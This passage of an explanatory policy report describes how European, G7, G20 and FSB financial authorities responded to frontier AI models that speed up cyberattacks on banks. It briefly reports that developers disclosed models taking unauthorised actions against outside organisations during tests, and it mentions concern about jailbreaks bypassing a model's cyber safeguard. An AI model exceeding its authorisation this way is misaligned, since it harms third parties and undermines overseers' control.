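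AFME also wanted banks to share less about their flaws. It asked supervisors to collect mainly aggregate data, and said it was asking lawmakers to let firms patch a flaw before reporting it to anyone, even a regulator. The concern is reasonable, since a supervisor's database of unpatched flaws at 110 banks would be a very attractive target for attackers. AFME therefore asked the ECB for more assurance that the ECB's own systems are secure.

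However, secrecy harms other banks when the flaw is in shared software. If one bank finds the flaw and takes two weeks to patch its own copy before reporting it, every other bank using the program loses two weeks in which it could have responded. A workable rule would probably require early, confidential reports of flaws in shared software and allow more time for flaws in programs that only one bank uses.

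### After 31 October

Outsiders have little way of judging the plans. Banks send them to their supervisors, and the ECB has promised to compare them and share its conclusions with the banks it supervises, but not with the public.

The ECB's annual review of banks gives an idea of where they started. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported on 20 November that the latest review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters had received poor supervisory scores. The review was a separate exercise, so its figures don't measure the quality of the action plans. The poor scores are more concerning than the 92% figure, which counts a bank with one minor deficiency the same as a bank with ten serious ones.

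In the same month, the ECB published *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026), a study of AI and cyber risk. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, the study found that euro-area banks' cybersecurity was generally at a high level, but that the banks depended on a concentrated group of suppliers and had unequal access to the newest models. A bank can be better defended than other companies and still not meet its supervisor's expectations.

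The study also drew on incident reports that banks must file under DORA. From the start of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, about a fifth of significant incidents at banks originated with outside providers, according to Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026), a Hungarian account. The figure covers incidents of every kind, so it doesn't show how often attackers used AI, but it does mean that a bank could carry out its own plan perfectly and still face a sizeable share of incidents through its providers.

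Portfolio also reports the study's argument that money will increasingly limit attackers more than skill does. This fits the BIS economists' expectation that less sophisticated attackers will join in as AI gets cheaper.

ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić told a conference in Frankfurt on 16 November that attackers could gain an advantage, at least in the short run, because financial institutions might face higher costs and tighter constraints in using AI for defence (Bentzien, in *Vujcic*). He said the ECB's concerns about AI a year earlier had mainly been about share prices. On 20 November, Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026) reported that Cornelia Holthausen, another ECB official, had warned that rapid advances in technology posed multiple risks to financial stability.

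By December, some in Europe were calling for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies (Clancy, 2026, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*). The ECB's approach is limited on patching because a bank can't install a patch that its supplier hasn't written.

### From doubt to a "severe" risk

European authorities initially held different views of Mythos. In the spring, Banco de España's economists wrote that nobody had fully and independently validated the model's capabilities, and that the announcement might partly be meant to promote Anthropic in a competitive market. They still thought preparation worthwhile because, even if Mythos proved no better than its rivals, AI models in general were improving and would spread.

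Banco de España considered the existing rules sound in principle but thought their assumptions about the speed, automation and scale of attacks needed updating. In July the ECB took much the same approach, keeping DORA and asking banks to apply it with faster attackers in mind.

The ESRB was more alarmed and raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It followed with a formal warning on 25 June, *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), which it published on the same day as Buch's letter. The warning called the new models a source of systemic risk for which no fully effective mitigation framework existed.

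By then the ESRB had AISI's test results, which Banco de España either did not have or did not use. The two institutions also answered different questions, so both can be right. Banco de España found no evidence of an *immediate* systemic threat, while the ESRB judged that the danger had grown and that banks would face several years of higher risk before better defences caught up.

In its July note, the ESRB predicted a "decisive" advantage for attackers in the short to medium term. This went further than its evidence, since it conceded in a footnote that data on how the models perform in the real world are limited. Vujčić's more cautious statement that the balance could shift towards attackers fits the evidence better, as does the BIS economists' similar conclusion.

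The ESRB wrote three hypothetical scenarios to show how a crisis might develop, without saying how likely they were. In the mildest, criminals use frontier models against smaller banks and crypto firms. Most banks suffer only minor losses, one goes into resolution (the official procedure for a failing bank), and some crypto firms go bankrupt, but the wider system keeps working. The others involve state-backed espionage and coordinated attacks on payment, clearing and settlement systems, possibly with a misinformation campaign to worsen the panic.

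### Comparing the tools

The ECB's request was one of several attempts by authorities outside the United States to deal with a model they didn't control. In early September the EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, had published a joint statement calling for a consistent, risk-based approach, according to XBRL International's *Europe's supervisors turn attention to frontier AI* (2026). The statement extended advice beyond the banks on Buch's list.

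Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued an advisory on the risks of frontier models. Buch listed it, along with Australian, Canadian and British documents, as guidance for euro-area banks to consult. The agency is responsible for national cybersecurity, while the Monetary Authority of Singapore supervises banks. The advisory therefore shows that Singapore's government saw a threat, but not what bank supervisors in Singapore, Tokyo, Seoul, Mumbai or Hong Kong required of banks.

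| Tool | Example | Result | What can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting with banks | ECB, 26 May | A chance to compare experiences | Little from outside |
| Required plan | ECB request, 7 July | Dated commitments, due by 31 October | Supervisors can compare each bank's progress with its plan |
| Formal warning | ESRB, 25 June | A published judgement, which the ESRB reassesses every quarter | The reasoning, but no action by a particular bank |
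| Guidance | EU supervisory authorities; Singapore's Cyber Security Agency | Published advice | The text, but not whether firms follow it |
| Contact with developers | European requests to Anthropic | Briefings and partial access, later withdrawn | Whether an institution has access |

Of these, the required plan gives supervisors the most to check. If a bank promises to cut the time it takes to patch internet-facing systems from 20 days to 4 by March, supervisors can check its records in April to see whether it did. They can also compare plans across banks. If most banks aim for 5 days and one aims for 25, supervisors can ask why. If 40 banks say the same supplier is keeping them from moving faster, the problem lies with the supplier.

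The ECB set no common target, so a bank can choose easy goals and meet all of them. Completing a plan also doesn't prove that the bank could survive an attack. To find that out, the supervisor has to test the bank, and it must first decide what kind of attacker to test it against.

### Judging a model without testing it

CPO Magazine reported that the European Commission and European finance ministers had asked Anthropic for access to Mythos without success, while OpenAI had said it would offer a comparable model to dozens of EU organisations. By late May, Anthropic had agreed to give the FSB and the Commission high-level briefings. Access later widened to institutions in some EU countries, but ended abruptly in June when the US government restricted exports of two advanced models.

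Christine Lagarde, who heads the ECB and chairs the ESRB, said in a speech in Frankfurt that Europeans regained access to a general-use model some weeks later, while the other model remained limited to organisations vetted by the US administration (The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*). European banks learned that they could lose a defensive tool overnight for reasons unrelated to them.

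Elderson argued in May that a lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction", because attackers might soon have the technology. He was right about most of what the ECB asked for. The slow bank in the earlier example is exposed for nearly 20 days whether attackers need 30 minutes or six hours to work out a flaw. A supervisor can see that this is too long without having run Mythos, and can also see that an obsolete server or a backup that nobody has tried to restore is a problem.

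Other decisions do depend on what a model can do. In a threat-led penetration test, hired specialists attack a bank as a real intruder would, and supervisors use the results to judge its defences. Banco de España wanted these specialists to be able to imitate attackers who use models like Mythos. The ESRB reports that models from late 2025 completed on average about 11 of the 32 steps (34%) in AISI's simulated attack, while the newest could complete all 32. Testers relying on the older models might never reach the defences that matter in the last 20 steps. A skilled human could continue by hand, but not as fast as the attacks that worry the authorities.

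European officials have partly filled the gap with tests run by others. The ESRB reproduced AISI's results in its note, and Lagarde cited a 32-step test in her speech. This is much better than relying on the developer, but summaries can leave out important details, such as Mythos Preview's success in only 3 of 10 attempts. European supervisors also can't tell AISI, a British agency, what to test next.

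Elderson also hoped that US banks operating in the euro area would share what they had learned from Mythos. The ECB supervises their European subsidiaries, so it could at least arrange meetings between them and their rivals. The banks could easily share general lessons, such as how many false alarms the model produces. The most useful findings would be harder to share because they concern flaws in a bank's own systems, which AFME's letter shows banks are reluctant to reveal even to a regulator.

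The ESRB responded that the EU needed timely access to new models for its institutions. It warned that giving only some countries or types of firm access would put the others at a disadvantage and fragment the single market. It also listed the authorities' own abilities as a weak point, because officials who don't understand what the models can do will set the wrong expectations and design the wrong stress tests.

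Banco de España wanted firms outside the United States to have access to Project Glasswing or something similar. It also wanted international arrangements for testing new models and sharing the results. Supervisors have a greater need for their own tests as developers become less open, a trend the bank noted. In an index compiled by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, leading developers met an average of 41% of the transparency criteria, 17 percentage points lower than in 2024.

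The EU has one legal route to such tests. The ESRB noted that the AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world once their model is on the EU market or people in the EU use its output, and suggested that enforcing the act could address some of the ESRB's concerns. Article 92 allows the Commission to request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. But the act does not oblige a developer to sell its model to European banks, and the Commission's power may not work against a company that keeps its model out of Europe or whose government has ordered it not to share the model.

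Even with full access, a bank that uses an outside company's model to search for flaws may have to send its source code or details of its defences to that company. The ECB's November study raised this problem, according to Portfolio. For a euro-area bank, the company would most likely be American, which would deepen the dependence on foreign technology that the ESRB had warned about.

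## The G7 finance track: from expert statements to joint exercises

European officials who wanted access to Claude Mythos Preview could raise this with the US government at the G7. Its finance track brings the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve together with their counterparts from Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the EU. In September 2025, the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which advises the finance ministers and central bank governors on cybersecurity, published a list of questions about AI for banks to consider. In October 2026, the ministers agreed to hold an exercise simulating an AI-driven attack on the financial system.

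### The questions of September 2025

The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) issued its statement on AI and cybersecurity about seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos. The group wrote that defenders can use AI to spot unusual network activity, detect fraud, summarise incidents for security staff, find software flaws and help decide which to patch first. Attackers can use it to write personalised phishing messages and to search networks and software libraries faster. They may also be able to use it to create malicious programs that change as they run to avoid detection.

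The group listed finding software flaws as one of the benefits of AI for defenders, and expected AI to help attackers mainly by speeding up reconnaissance. Mythos later made this division look too simple, because attackers can use the same model as banks to find the same flaws.

The statement also covers attacks on AI systems themselves. For example, a criminal could tamper with the data that a fraud-detection program learns from, so that it treats transfers of stolen money as normal. The group also warned that an incident at a widely used AI provider could affect many financial institutions, depending on how critical the service is and how easily they can replace it.

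The group then offered seven questions for financial firms to consider. One is whether a firm's incident plans account for AI-enhanced attacks, and another is how the firm will get enough expertise to evaluate its own use of AI. The group also advised authorities, in similarly general terms, to build up their knowledge and talk to technology firms. It said the statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations".

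The group has good reason for such caution, because it cannot make rules and its members work under different national laws. They can therefore agree on a question much more easily than on a requirement. Supervisors can add requirements in their own jurisdictions. The European Central Bank's July 2026 request for action plans, for example, covered some of the same issues and set a deadline.

### Frontier models reach the communiqués

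The G7's finance chiefs met in Washington on 16 April 2026, nine days after the US Treasury's meeting with the bank chiefs. The French Ministry of the Economy (2026), which held the G7 presidency with the Banque de France, issued a press release covering the war in the Middle East, critical minerals and Ukraine. The release doesn't mention AI, although the finance chiefs discussed AI governance that week.

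A month later, the G7's formal agenda for 18 and 19 May included possible attacks that use the latest AI models against financial systems, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Finance Chiefs Kick Off 2-Day Meeting in Paris* (2026). The ministers and governors reported in their communiqué (G7, 2026) that the Cyber Expert Group was doing more work to map AI's cybersecurity risks and opportunities "in light of the recent developments regarding frontier AI models". Where appropriate, the group would also improve information sharing and identify best practices.

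The communiqué names no model, but Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, gave Mythos as an example of the recent developments when she briefed reporters that day, according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026).

The May text went further than the general questions of the previous September because it gave the expert group a task. But the ministers set no deadline for the map and didn't promise to publish it. They did set a November date for a separate G7 "AI dashboard", which may include surveys of how firms expect AI to affect productivity and jobs.

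The G7 leaders took up the subject at their summit in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. In a joint statement, they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector, and to consider its effects on productivity and labour markets. The leaders also repeated the request for the Cyber Expert Group to share information and identify best practices. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea, which attended as partners, supported the statement.

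Much of this repeated what the ministers wrote in May, but the leaders added technology companies to the list of those who should join the discussions. This matters because banks and their supervisors can describe what would happen if a payment system failed, but they have to ask developers what the next model will be able to do. The request also gives finance ministries a reason to insist on a role in their governments' AI policy, which a technology or security department usually runs.

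### The US restriction on foreign access

Three days before the summit, the US government had shown how easily the other members could lose access to these models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter about two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a Mythos-class model for general release, with safeguards that passed questions on subjects such as cybersecurity to a less capable model. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the letter required Anthropic to get US permission before letting any foreign national use either model.

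The order, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". It even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer, including Americans. Cutting off only foreign nationals would have been difficult, since an American bank may well have British or Indian engineers on the team that uses the model.

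Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguard that kept Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the government that the models were vulnerable to jailbreaks. Anthropic defended its safeguards.

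The restriction lasted 18 days. The government partly eased it on 26 June, letting around 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. But Mythos 5 stayed limited to vetted organisations, as Lagarde noted.

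The episode also changed what developers could expect from the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter to Anthropic that the company had agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the administration had approved. Both companies went along with the government's demands, although Ghaffary and Eastland note that lawyers questioned whether export controls could properly be used this way.

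The letter came from the Commerce Department, which was awkward for the other G7 finance ministries because their usual contact in Washington is the Treasury.

### The "trusted partners" proposal

The order prompted G7 leaders to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme, which would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models despite the restrictions. According to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times from the last day of the summit, the scheme's purpose is to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. The leaders' joint statement doesn't mention the scheme. The US lifted its order two weeks later, which made the scheme less urgent, but the decision doesn't prevent a similar order in future.

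Who got access to the model first would depend heavily on whether the partners were countries or companies. If Italy were a partner, its government could put forward a small bank or a payment operator that needed help. If the partners were companies, large banks with offices in New York would probably get access first. They are also best able to manage without the model, since they have more security staff.

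The US has a reasonable argument for keeping the list short, because every new user is another possible source of leaks or misuse. But at a lunch in Évian with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said it was in the interest of both the US and the EU for Europeans to use the best models, because "our financial systems are interconnected".

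If an attack stops a Frankfurt bank from making payments, a New York bank that it owes money runs short of cash, however good the New York bank's own software is. Having more users would therefore protect American banks too.

Finance ministries also have their own reasons to want access. They are responsible for tax and payment systems that attackers could target, and they may have to pay to rescue a failing bank. They also borrow constantly. Suppose a government must repay €10 billion of bonds on Wednesday and plans to raise the money by selling new ones on Tuesday. If an attack stops the banks from bidding, the ministry must find €10 billion elsewhere within a day, even if investors still trust the government. This would be less likely if the ministry could have its own systems and those of its main dealers checked before an attack.

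Elderson is still right that banks have plenty to fix without Mythos. A few weeks without it matter most to a bank that already patches flaws within days and is using the model to search for more.

### The exercise of May 2026

The Cyber Expert Group concluded a "cross-border coordination exercise" on 18 May, while the ministers were discussing AI in Paris. The exercise, which the Bank of Canada (2026) announced in July, simulated a large-scale cyberattack on all the G7 jurisdictions and brought together finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities.

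The announcement doesn't say that the scenario involved AI, and mentions AI only in a list of the group's recent publications. The exercise ended less than six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, so the organisers had probably settled most of the scenario before the model was announced. It would therefore be wrong to present the exercise as the G7's response to frontier models. It is still relevant to them because officials fear that such models will make events like a simultaneous attack on every G7 country more likely, and many of the decisions would be the same whether a person or an AI found the flaw.

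The exercise followed one in 2024 that practised coordination and communication between the G7's financial authorities. This time, officials tested improvements to incident response, recovery and crisis communication that earlier exercises and workshops had suggested. The group has also adopted a long-term strategy for holding such exercises more often and more consistently. This strategy may prove more valuable than any single exercise, because officials change jobs and contact lists go out of date within a couple of years.

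### The agreement in Bangkok

The G7 finance chiefs met again on 15 October, during the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok. Afterwards, Katayama told reporters that the G7 deputies, the senior officials who prepare the meetings, had been discussing "tabletop exercises on frontier AI" and that ministers had now approved the idea. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through their decisions in an invented crisis without touching any real systems.

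An official at Japan's finance ministry, cited in the Indian Express, said the G7's finance authorities will develop the simulations themselves and use them to test how they would respond to AI-driven cyberattacks. The results should show whether existing protocols work and help officials revise their crisis manuals. Private financial institutions may take part, depending on the simulation, the official said.

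LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026) relays the Financial Times's reporting on possible scenarios. In one, attackers use AI to strengthen a cyberattack, and in another, they attack the infrastructure that AI depends on. The second is a useful addition because a bank that relies on an AI model to find intruders could lose its defences when the model's supplier goes down. LB.ua also reports that South Korea's president had recently spoken of signs that attackers were using AI models against banks.

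| | Exercise concluded in May 2026 | Exercises agreed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Large cyberattack on all G7 jurisdictions; no AI element announced | AI-driven cyberattacks; possibly an attack on AI infrastructure |
| Participants | Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors, market authorities | Finance ministries and central banks; private financial institutions in some cases |
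| Purpose | Test improvements identified in earlier exercises | Test existing protocols and revise manuals |
| Status | Completed | No date announced as of 17 October |

The public commitment is weaker than the headlines suggested. The French presidency's communiqué, as quoted in Radiocor's *G7*, reports only that ministers and governors discussed frontier models' effect on cyber risks in the financial sector and ways to strengthen "collective preparedness". Radiocor regarded this as partial confirmation of the Financial Times story. Katayama attended the meeting and spoke on the record, so there is little reason to doubt the agreement, but the other governments haven't committed to a timetable. Officials had announced no date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026), and there appear to be no reports of an exercise in the following weeks.

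The G7's digital ministers, who were working on a similar problem, met online on 20 October to discuss AI security. The chair's statement raised the option of a high-level group of experts (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). Such a group could give finance officials technical knowledge they lack, but it would also be one more body for them to keep informed during an attack.

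### What a tabletop exercise can find

At its most basic, an exercise tests whether officials know whom to call. Suppose each of the seven countries involves four authorities: a finance ministry, a central bank, a bank supervisor and a market regulator. That makes 28 bodies and 378 possible pairs. If each country names one lead authority to deal with the other countries, 42 links are enough, with 21 between the leads and 21 connecting each lead to the other three authorities in its own country.

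This is much easier to manage, but if one lead doesn't answer, the other three authorities in that country hear nothing from abroad. When it is 10 am on a Tuesday in Tokyo in early October, it is 2 am in London and 9 pm on Monday in Washington. An exercise will show whether the arrangement works if it begins without warning at that hour, but not if everybody has known the date for a month.

Exercises can also uncover conflicting rules. Suppose a bank that operates in two G7 countries finds that attackers have used an unpatched flaw. One country requires it to publish the details within a day, while the other orders it to keep the flaw secret until a patch exists. If officials discover the conflict in an exercise, lawyers have months to settle it, but in a real attack the bank would have less than a day to decide which law to break.

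A frontier AI scenario would raise questions that an ordinary cyber exercise might miss, such as who calls the AI developer and what they can ask for. If the attackers seem to be using a commercial model, the developer may be able to cut them off, but no finance ministry or central bank can order it to. If the defenders urgently need a restricted model, the June episode suggests that the decision may rest with the US Commerce Department. Neither the department nor the developers are among those named for either exercise. It would be better to invite them, though an exercise without them could still reveal that officials had nobody to call.

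Speed is another difference. Intruders take 29 minutes on average to spread, according to CrowdStrike, so if officials need two hours to arrange a joint call, an intruder has had about four times as long as necessary. The organisers could test this by letting the simulated attack continue while participants talk. If the attack pauses after each move, as it can in a tabletop exercise, officials will overestimate how fast they are.

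### Where the flight simulator comparison fails

A person familiar with the G7 discussions compared the planned exercises to testing pilots' reactions in a flight simulator. The comparison is fair for the people taking part, but not for the banks' computer systems. A flight simulator uses data from real aircraft to calculate how an aircraft responds, whereas the organisers of a tabletop exercise decide how the banks' systems respond.

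This can lead to badly wrong plans. Suppose a central bank would have to lend $10 billion for each day that a large bank couldn't receive payments. If the script has the bank back in service after one day, officials will plan to lend $10 billion. If a real rebuild would take five days, they will need $50 billion. The exercise wouldn't reveal the $40 billion shortfall, even if everyone in it performed perfectly.

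A bank has to rebuild something to find out how long a rebuild takes, and hire people to attack its payment system to find out whether an intruder can reach it. The G7's exercises can't replace either test, but their organisers could use the results. If national tests show that banks need between two and six days to recover, the organisers should write a scenario that lasts six days. Private banks would be especially useful here because they know better than any ministry which of their backups have been tested.

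An exercise also can't show how likely an attack is, because its organisers assume that the attackers succeeded. Even a frightening result is therefore no evidence that frontier models can stop payments across seven countries. An exercise can't reproduce how customers and investors would behave if real money were at stake, either.

Outsiders may never learn much about the results. The Bank of Canada called the May exercise a success but didn't describe anything that went wrong. Some secrecy is sensible, since a list of gaps in the G7's crisis plans would help an attacker. But the group could publish a few measurements without revealing those gaps. If the authorities needed three hours to hold their first joint call in one exercise and 40 minutes in the next, that would be better evidence of progress than another statement of their commitment to cooperation.

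## The Financial Stability Board's request to the G20 on model release

The G7's exercises prepare officials to respond once an attack has begun. On 28 August 2026, seven weeks before the G7 approved them, Andrew Bailey asked the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors to act much earlier, when a developer decides whether to release a model. Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, was writing as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The ministers and governors met in Asheville, North Carolina, three days later. Their statement mentions AI in five of its 17 paragraphs but does not mention the release of models.

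### What Bailey asked for

In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned about government debt, private credit, borrowing by investors, high share prices and frontier AI. He wrote that the most immediate concern for the financial system was cyber risk, because frontier models could change the speed, scale and economics of attacks.

Some of what followed was advice Bailey had already given British banks. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) lists better handling of software flaws, the ability to rebuild systems from bare metal, and more resilient outside suppliers. He also wrote that differences in countries' laws, cyber defences and ability to recover "may themselves become a source of vulnerability", according to Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*, a Wall Street Journal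 report. A bank in a well-prepared country can still be unable to make payments for days if it depends on a supplier in a country that recovers slowly.

He also wrote that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing the "development, release, and deployment" of advanced frontier models. Supporting safe and responsible release "on a global basis" should be a priority, according to CNA's *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says*, a Reuters report.

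A release protocol is an agreed procedure for deciding whether, when and to whom a developer makes a frontier model available. The letter has little room to describe one, since it is two pages long and also covers the bond market. A protocol might require a developer to notify a public authority and let independent testers try the model. If the tests revealed dangerous hacking abilities, companies that maintain important software would get the model first, and everyone else would get it after those companies had issued patches. Parts of this already exist. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to notify the European Commission, the US has ordered a voluntary framework, and Anthropic designed Project Glasswing itself.

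"Development" covers what happens inside the company before release, including tests. This was a current issue when Bailey wrote, because that summer several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their models had taken unauthorised actions against outside organisations during tests. Martin reports that evaluations at Meta and at AISI also led to unauthorised activity.

These incidents happened in tests, so a procedure for release alone would not have prevented them. Bailey included development among the things that governments lack protocols for, which covers such tests, but his request is narrower. According to the press release that accompanied the letter (FSB, 2026), he called on jurisdictions to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment". A government that took this literally would check a model before it reached customers but would not oversee the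 developer's own testing.

"On a global basis" is also ambiguous. It could mean that developers everywhere should follow safe procedures, or that users everywhere should be able to get models that have passed them. European and British banks cared about access as well as safety because the US had cut foreigners off from Mythos 5 in June. Bailey tied safe release to economic growth as well as financial stability, which suggests he wanted both safety and access. These aims can conflict, because a developer that cautiously limits a dangerous model to vetted American companies leaves a bank in Lisbon to find its own flaws without the best tool.

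### Why the request was unusual

The FSB chair writes to the G20 before most of its finance meetings, usually about markets. The October 2025 letter (FSB, 2025) covered geopolitical tension, trade and asset prices that looked too high. In April 2026 Bailey wrote mainly about the war in the Middle East and the danger of several shocks at once. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* notes that his focus on AI in August departed from his previous two letters.

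The FSB had been moving toward this request since June, when its members discussed frontier models at a plenary meeting. The FSB said they were concerned that such models could sharply increase cyber risks and that rushed patching could cause further problems. Both concerns were about how financial firms should cope with existing models.

Financial authorities normally address how banks prepare for AI risk. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* describes a bulletin on frontier AI that Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published in April and updated in July. The bulletin names Claude Mythos Preview and describes its ability to find and combine flaws "at machine speed". The supervisor asked Canadian banks to prepare for Mythos, basing its guidance on three existing frameworks for banks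 that cover technology, operational risk and suppliers, but made no request of Anthropic.

PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* interprets Bailey's letter as a call for financial regulators to push safety controls "further upstream", to developers and the period before release. This gets the direction right but slightly overstates Bailey's request. He asked jurisdictions to take "appropriate steps" to support safe release, which a government could do through a voluntary agreement that doesn't involve its financial regulators.

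There is a good economic reason to act before a model is released. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in a program that 500 banks use, and each bank needs 20 days to patch it. If the developer releases the model at once and attackers find the flaw on the first day, the banks' exposure totals 10,000 bank-days (500 times 20). If the developer gives the banks and the program's maker a 20-day head start, the total is zero. To get the same result without a delay, all 500 banks would have to patch on the first day, which few could do safely.

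The developer loses 20 days of sales by delaying, while the harm from early release falls mostly on banks and their customers. A developer may therefore release too soon even if a delay would be better overall. Competition makes this worse. If a rival releases an equally capable model on day 5, the banks are still exposed for 15 days (7,500 bank-days), and the developer that waited has lost sales for a much smaller benefit. This scenario is the best argument for common rules, and it is realistic given how soon GPT-5.5 followed Mythos.

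The request's weakness is that few of its recipients control AI releases, though finance ministers sit in cabinet with the ministers who might. The main exception was the United States, which held the G20 presidency and whose Treasury had been working on the voluntary framework since June.

Bailey's observation that "many" jurisdictions lack protocols is also weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese. A country with no leading developer could use a release protocol to keep a model off its local market, but an attacker abroad could still use that model against its banks. If the United States and China both had effective protocols, most of the release problem would be under control, even if no other country had one. Smaller countries' protocols matter more for deployment, where a government can control what local banks and power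 companies connect a model to.

### What the ministers agreed in Asheville

The G20 (2026) chair's statement of 1 September reflects a different set of priorities.

| Subject | Bailey's letter | G20 chair's statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment | High valuations and borrowing could deepen a market fall | Could raise productivity, though governments should address the risks (paragraph 5) |
| Growth | Safe release would support it | Economies that adopt AI responsibly will "likely set the pace of global growth" (paragraph 7) |
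| Cybersecurity | Frontier AI could make attacks faster, larger and cheaper | AI can help strengthen cyber resilience (paragraph 5) |
| Financial firms | Prepare for attacks on many firms at once; be able to rebuild from bare metal | Ministers look forward to the FSB's final practices for adopting AI (paragraph 15) |
| Release of frontier models | Many jurisdictions lack protocols; safe release should be a priority | Not mentioned |

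On cybersecurity, Bailey treated AI mainly as a threat to banks' defences, although he accepted that it could also strengthen them. The ministers mentioned only the benefit, at the end of a sentence welcoming AI investment. When they discussed criminals' use of AI, in paragraph 17, their concern was fraud. They did not use the term "frontier AI", and the word "frontier" appears only in a line about "the frontiers of global prosperity".

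The ministers came closest to Bailey's request in paragraph 5, where they recognised the importance of addressing AI's risks, "including potential financial sector and other sector-specific risks". Governments could cite this wording to support a release protocol or to argue that existing bank rules are enough. In paragraph 6, central banks undertook to distinguish real gains in what economies can produce from changes in demand as AI spreads, which matters for setting interest rates but is unrelated to model safety.

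China's objections do not explain the omission, because China objected to none of the five paragraphs that mention AI (5, 6, 7, 15 and 17). According to a note to the statement, all members present agreed to it except China, which objected to paragraphs 4 (energy trade and the Strait of Hormuz), 10 and 11 (imbalances in trade and finance between countries) and 13 (government debt). The numbering on the US Treasury's web page restarts under each heading, so readers could mistake the fourth paragraph under the heading on growth, which is about AI, for paragraph 4. Counted from the top of the statement, it is paragraph 7.

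So the US and China could at least accept the same wording on AI four weeks before Trump and Xi agreed to their own dialogue. But that wording did not commit either country to restrain a developer.

Timing may partly explain the silence. Bailey's letter is dated the Friday before the meeting began on Monday, and deputies usually negotiate most of such a statement well in advance. Politics probably explains more of it, since the US had opted in June for voluntary cooperation with developers and its G20 programme centred on growth and lighter regulation. In paragraph 9, the ministers called on international standard setters to "support private sector-led innovation". The members were also quarrelling about other things, and Kirton (2026), in *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville*, mentions steep new US tariffs on Canada and others. None of this shows that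 the ministers rejected Bailey's request, and they may have discussed it in private.

### The FSB's twelve practices for banks

The US presidency requested the FSB's "Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of AI", which the ministers said they were looking forward to. The FSB published a draft on 10 June and took comments until 22 July. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists the draft's subjects, which fall into three groups.

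| Group | Subjects of the practices |
|---|---|
| Running the firm | Strategy and board oversight; governance and accountability; including AI in general risk management; ability to adapt |
| Managing each use of AI | Assessing its importance and risks; choosing a model; data; explainability and transparency; performance; human oversight |
| Technology and suppliers | Cyber and other IT risks; dependence on outside suppliers |

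Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to pay invoices. Under these practices, the bank would work out how much damage the agent could do, choose a suitable model, check the data, decide what the agent may do alone, and monitor it until it is retired. The June draft suggested human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set amount, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), a Reuters report. If only payments above $10,000 needed approval, an agent could wrongly make 1,000 payments of $9,000 without it, for a total of $9 million, so the bank would also need a limit on the daily total.

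Many firms already face such choices. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited in the same report, 52% of financial-sector respondents were using or piloting AI agents.

The clearest known change in the final text, which the FSB published on 15 October, is that the FSB dropped its June suggestion that firms could adapt their personnel procedures to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB wrote that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

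The FSB now warns that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or instructions. This wording is better than the draft's because a manager can reasonably relax the checks on someone who has handled payments reliably for a year, but an agent with the same record may behave differently when the bank connects it to another program. The summer's incidents may have influenced the revision, but the FSB could equally have been responding to comments on the draft.

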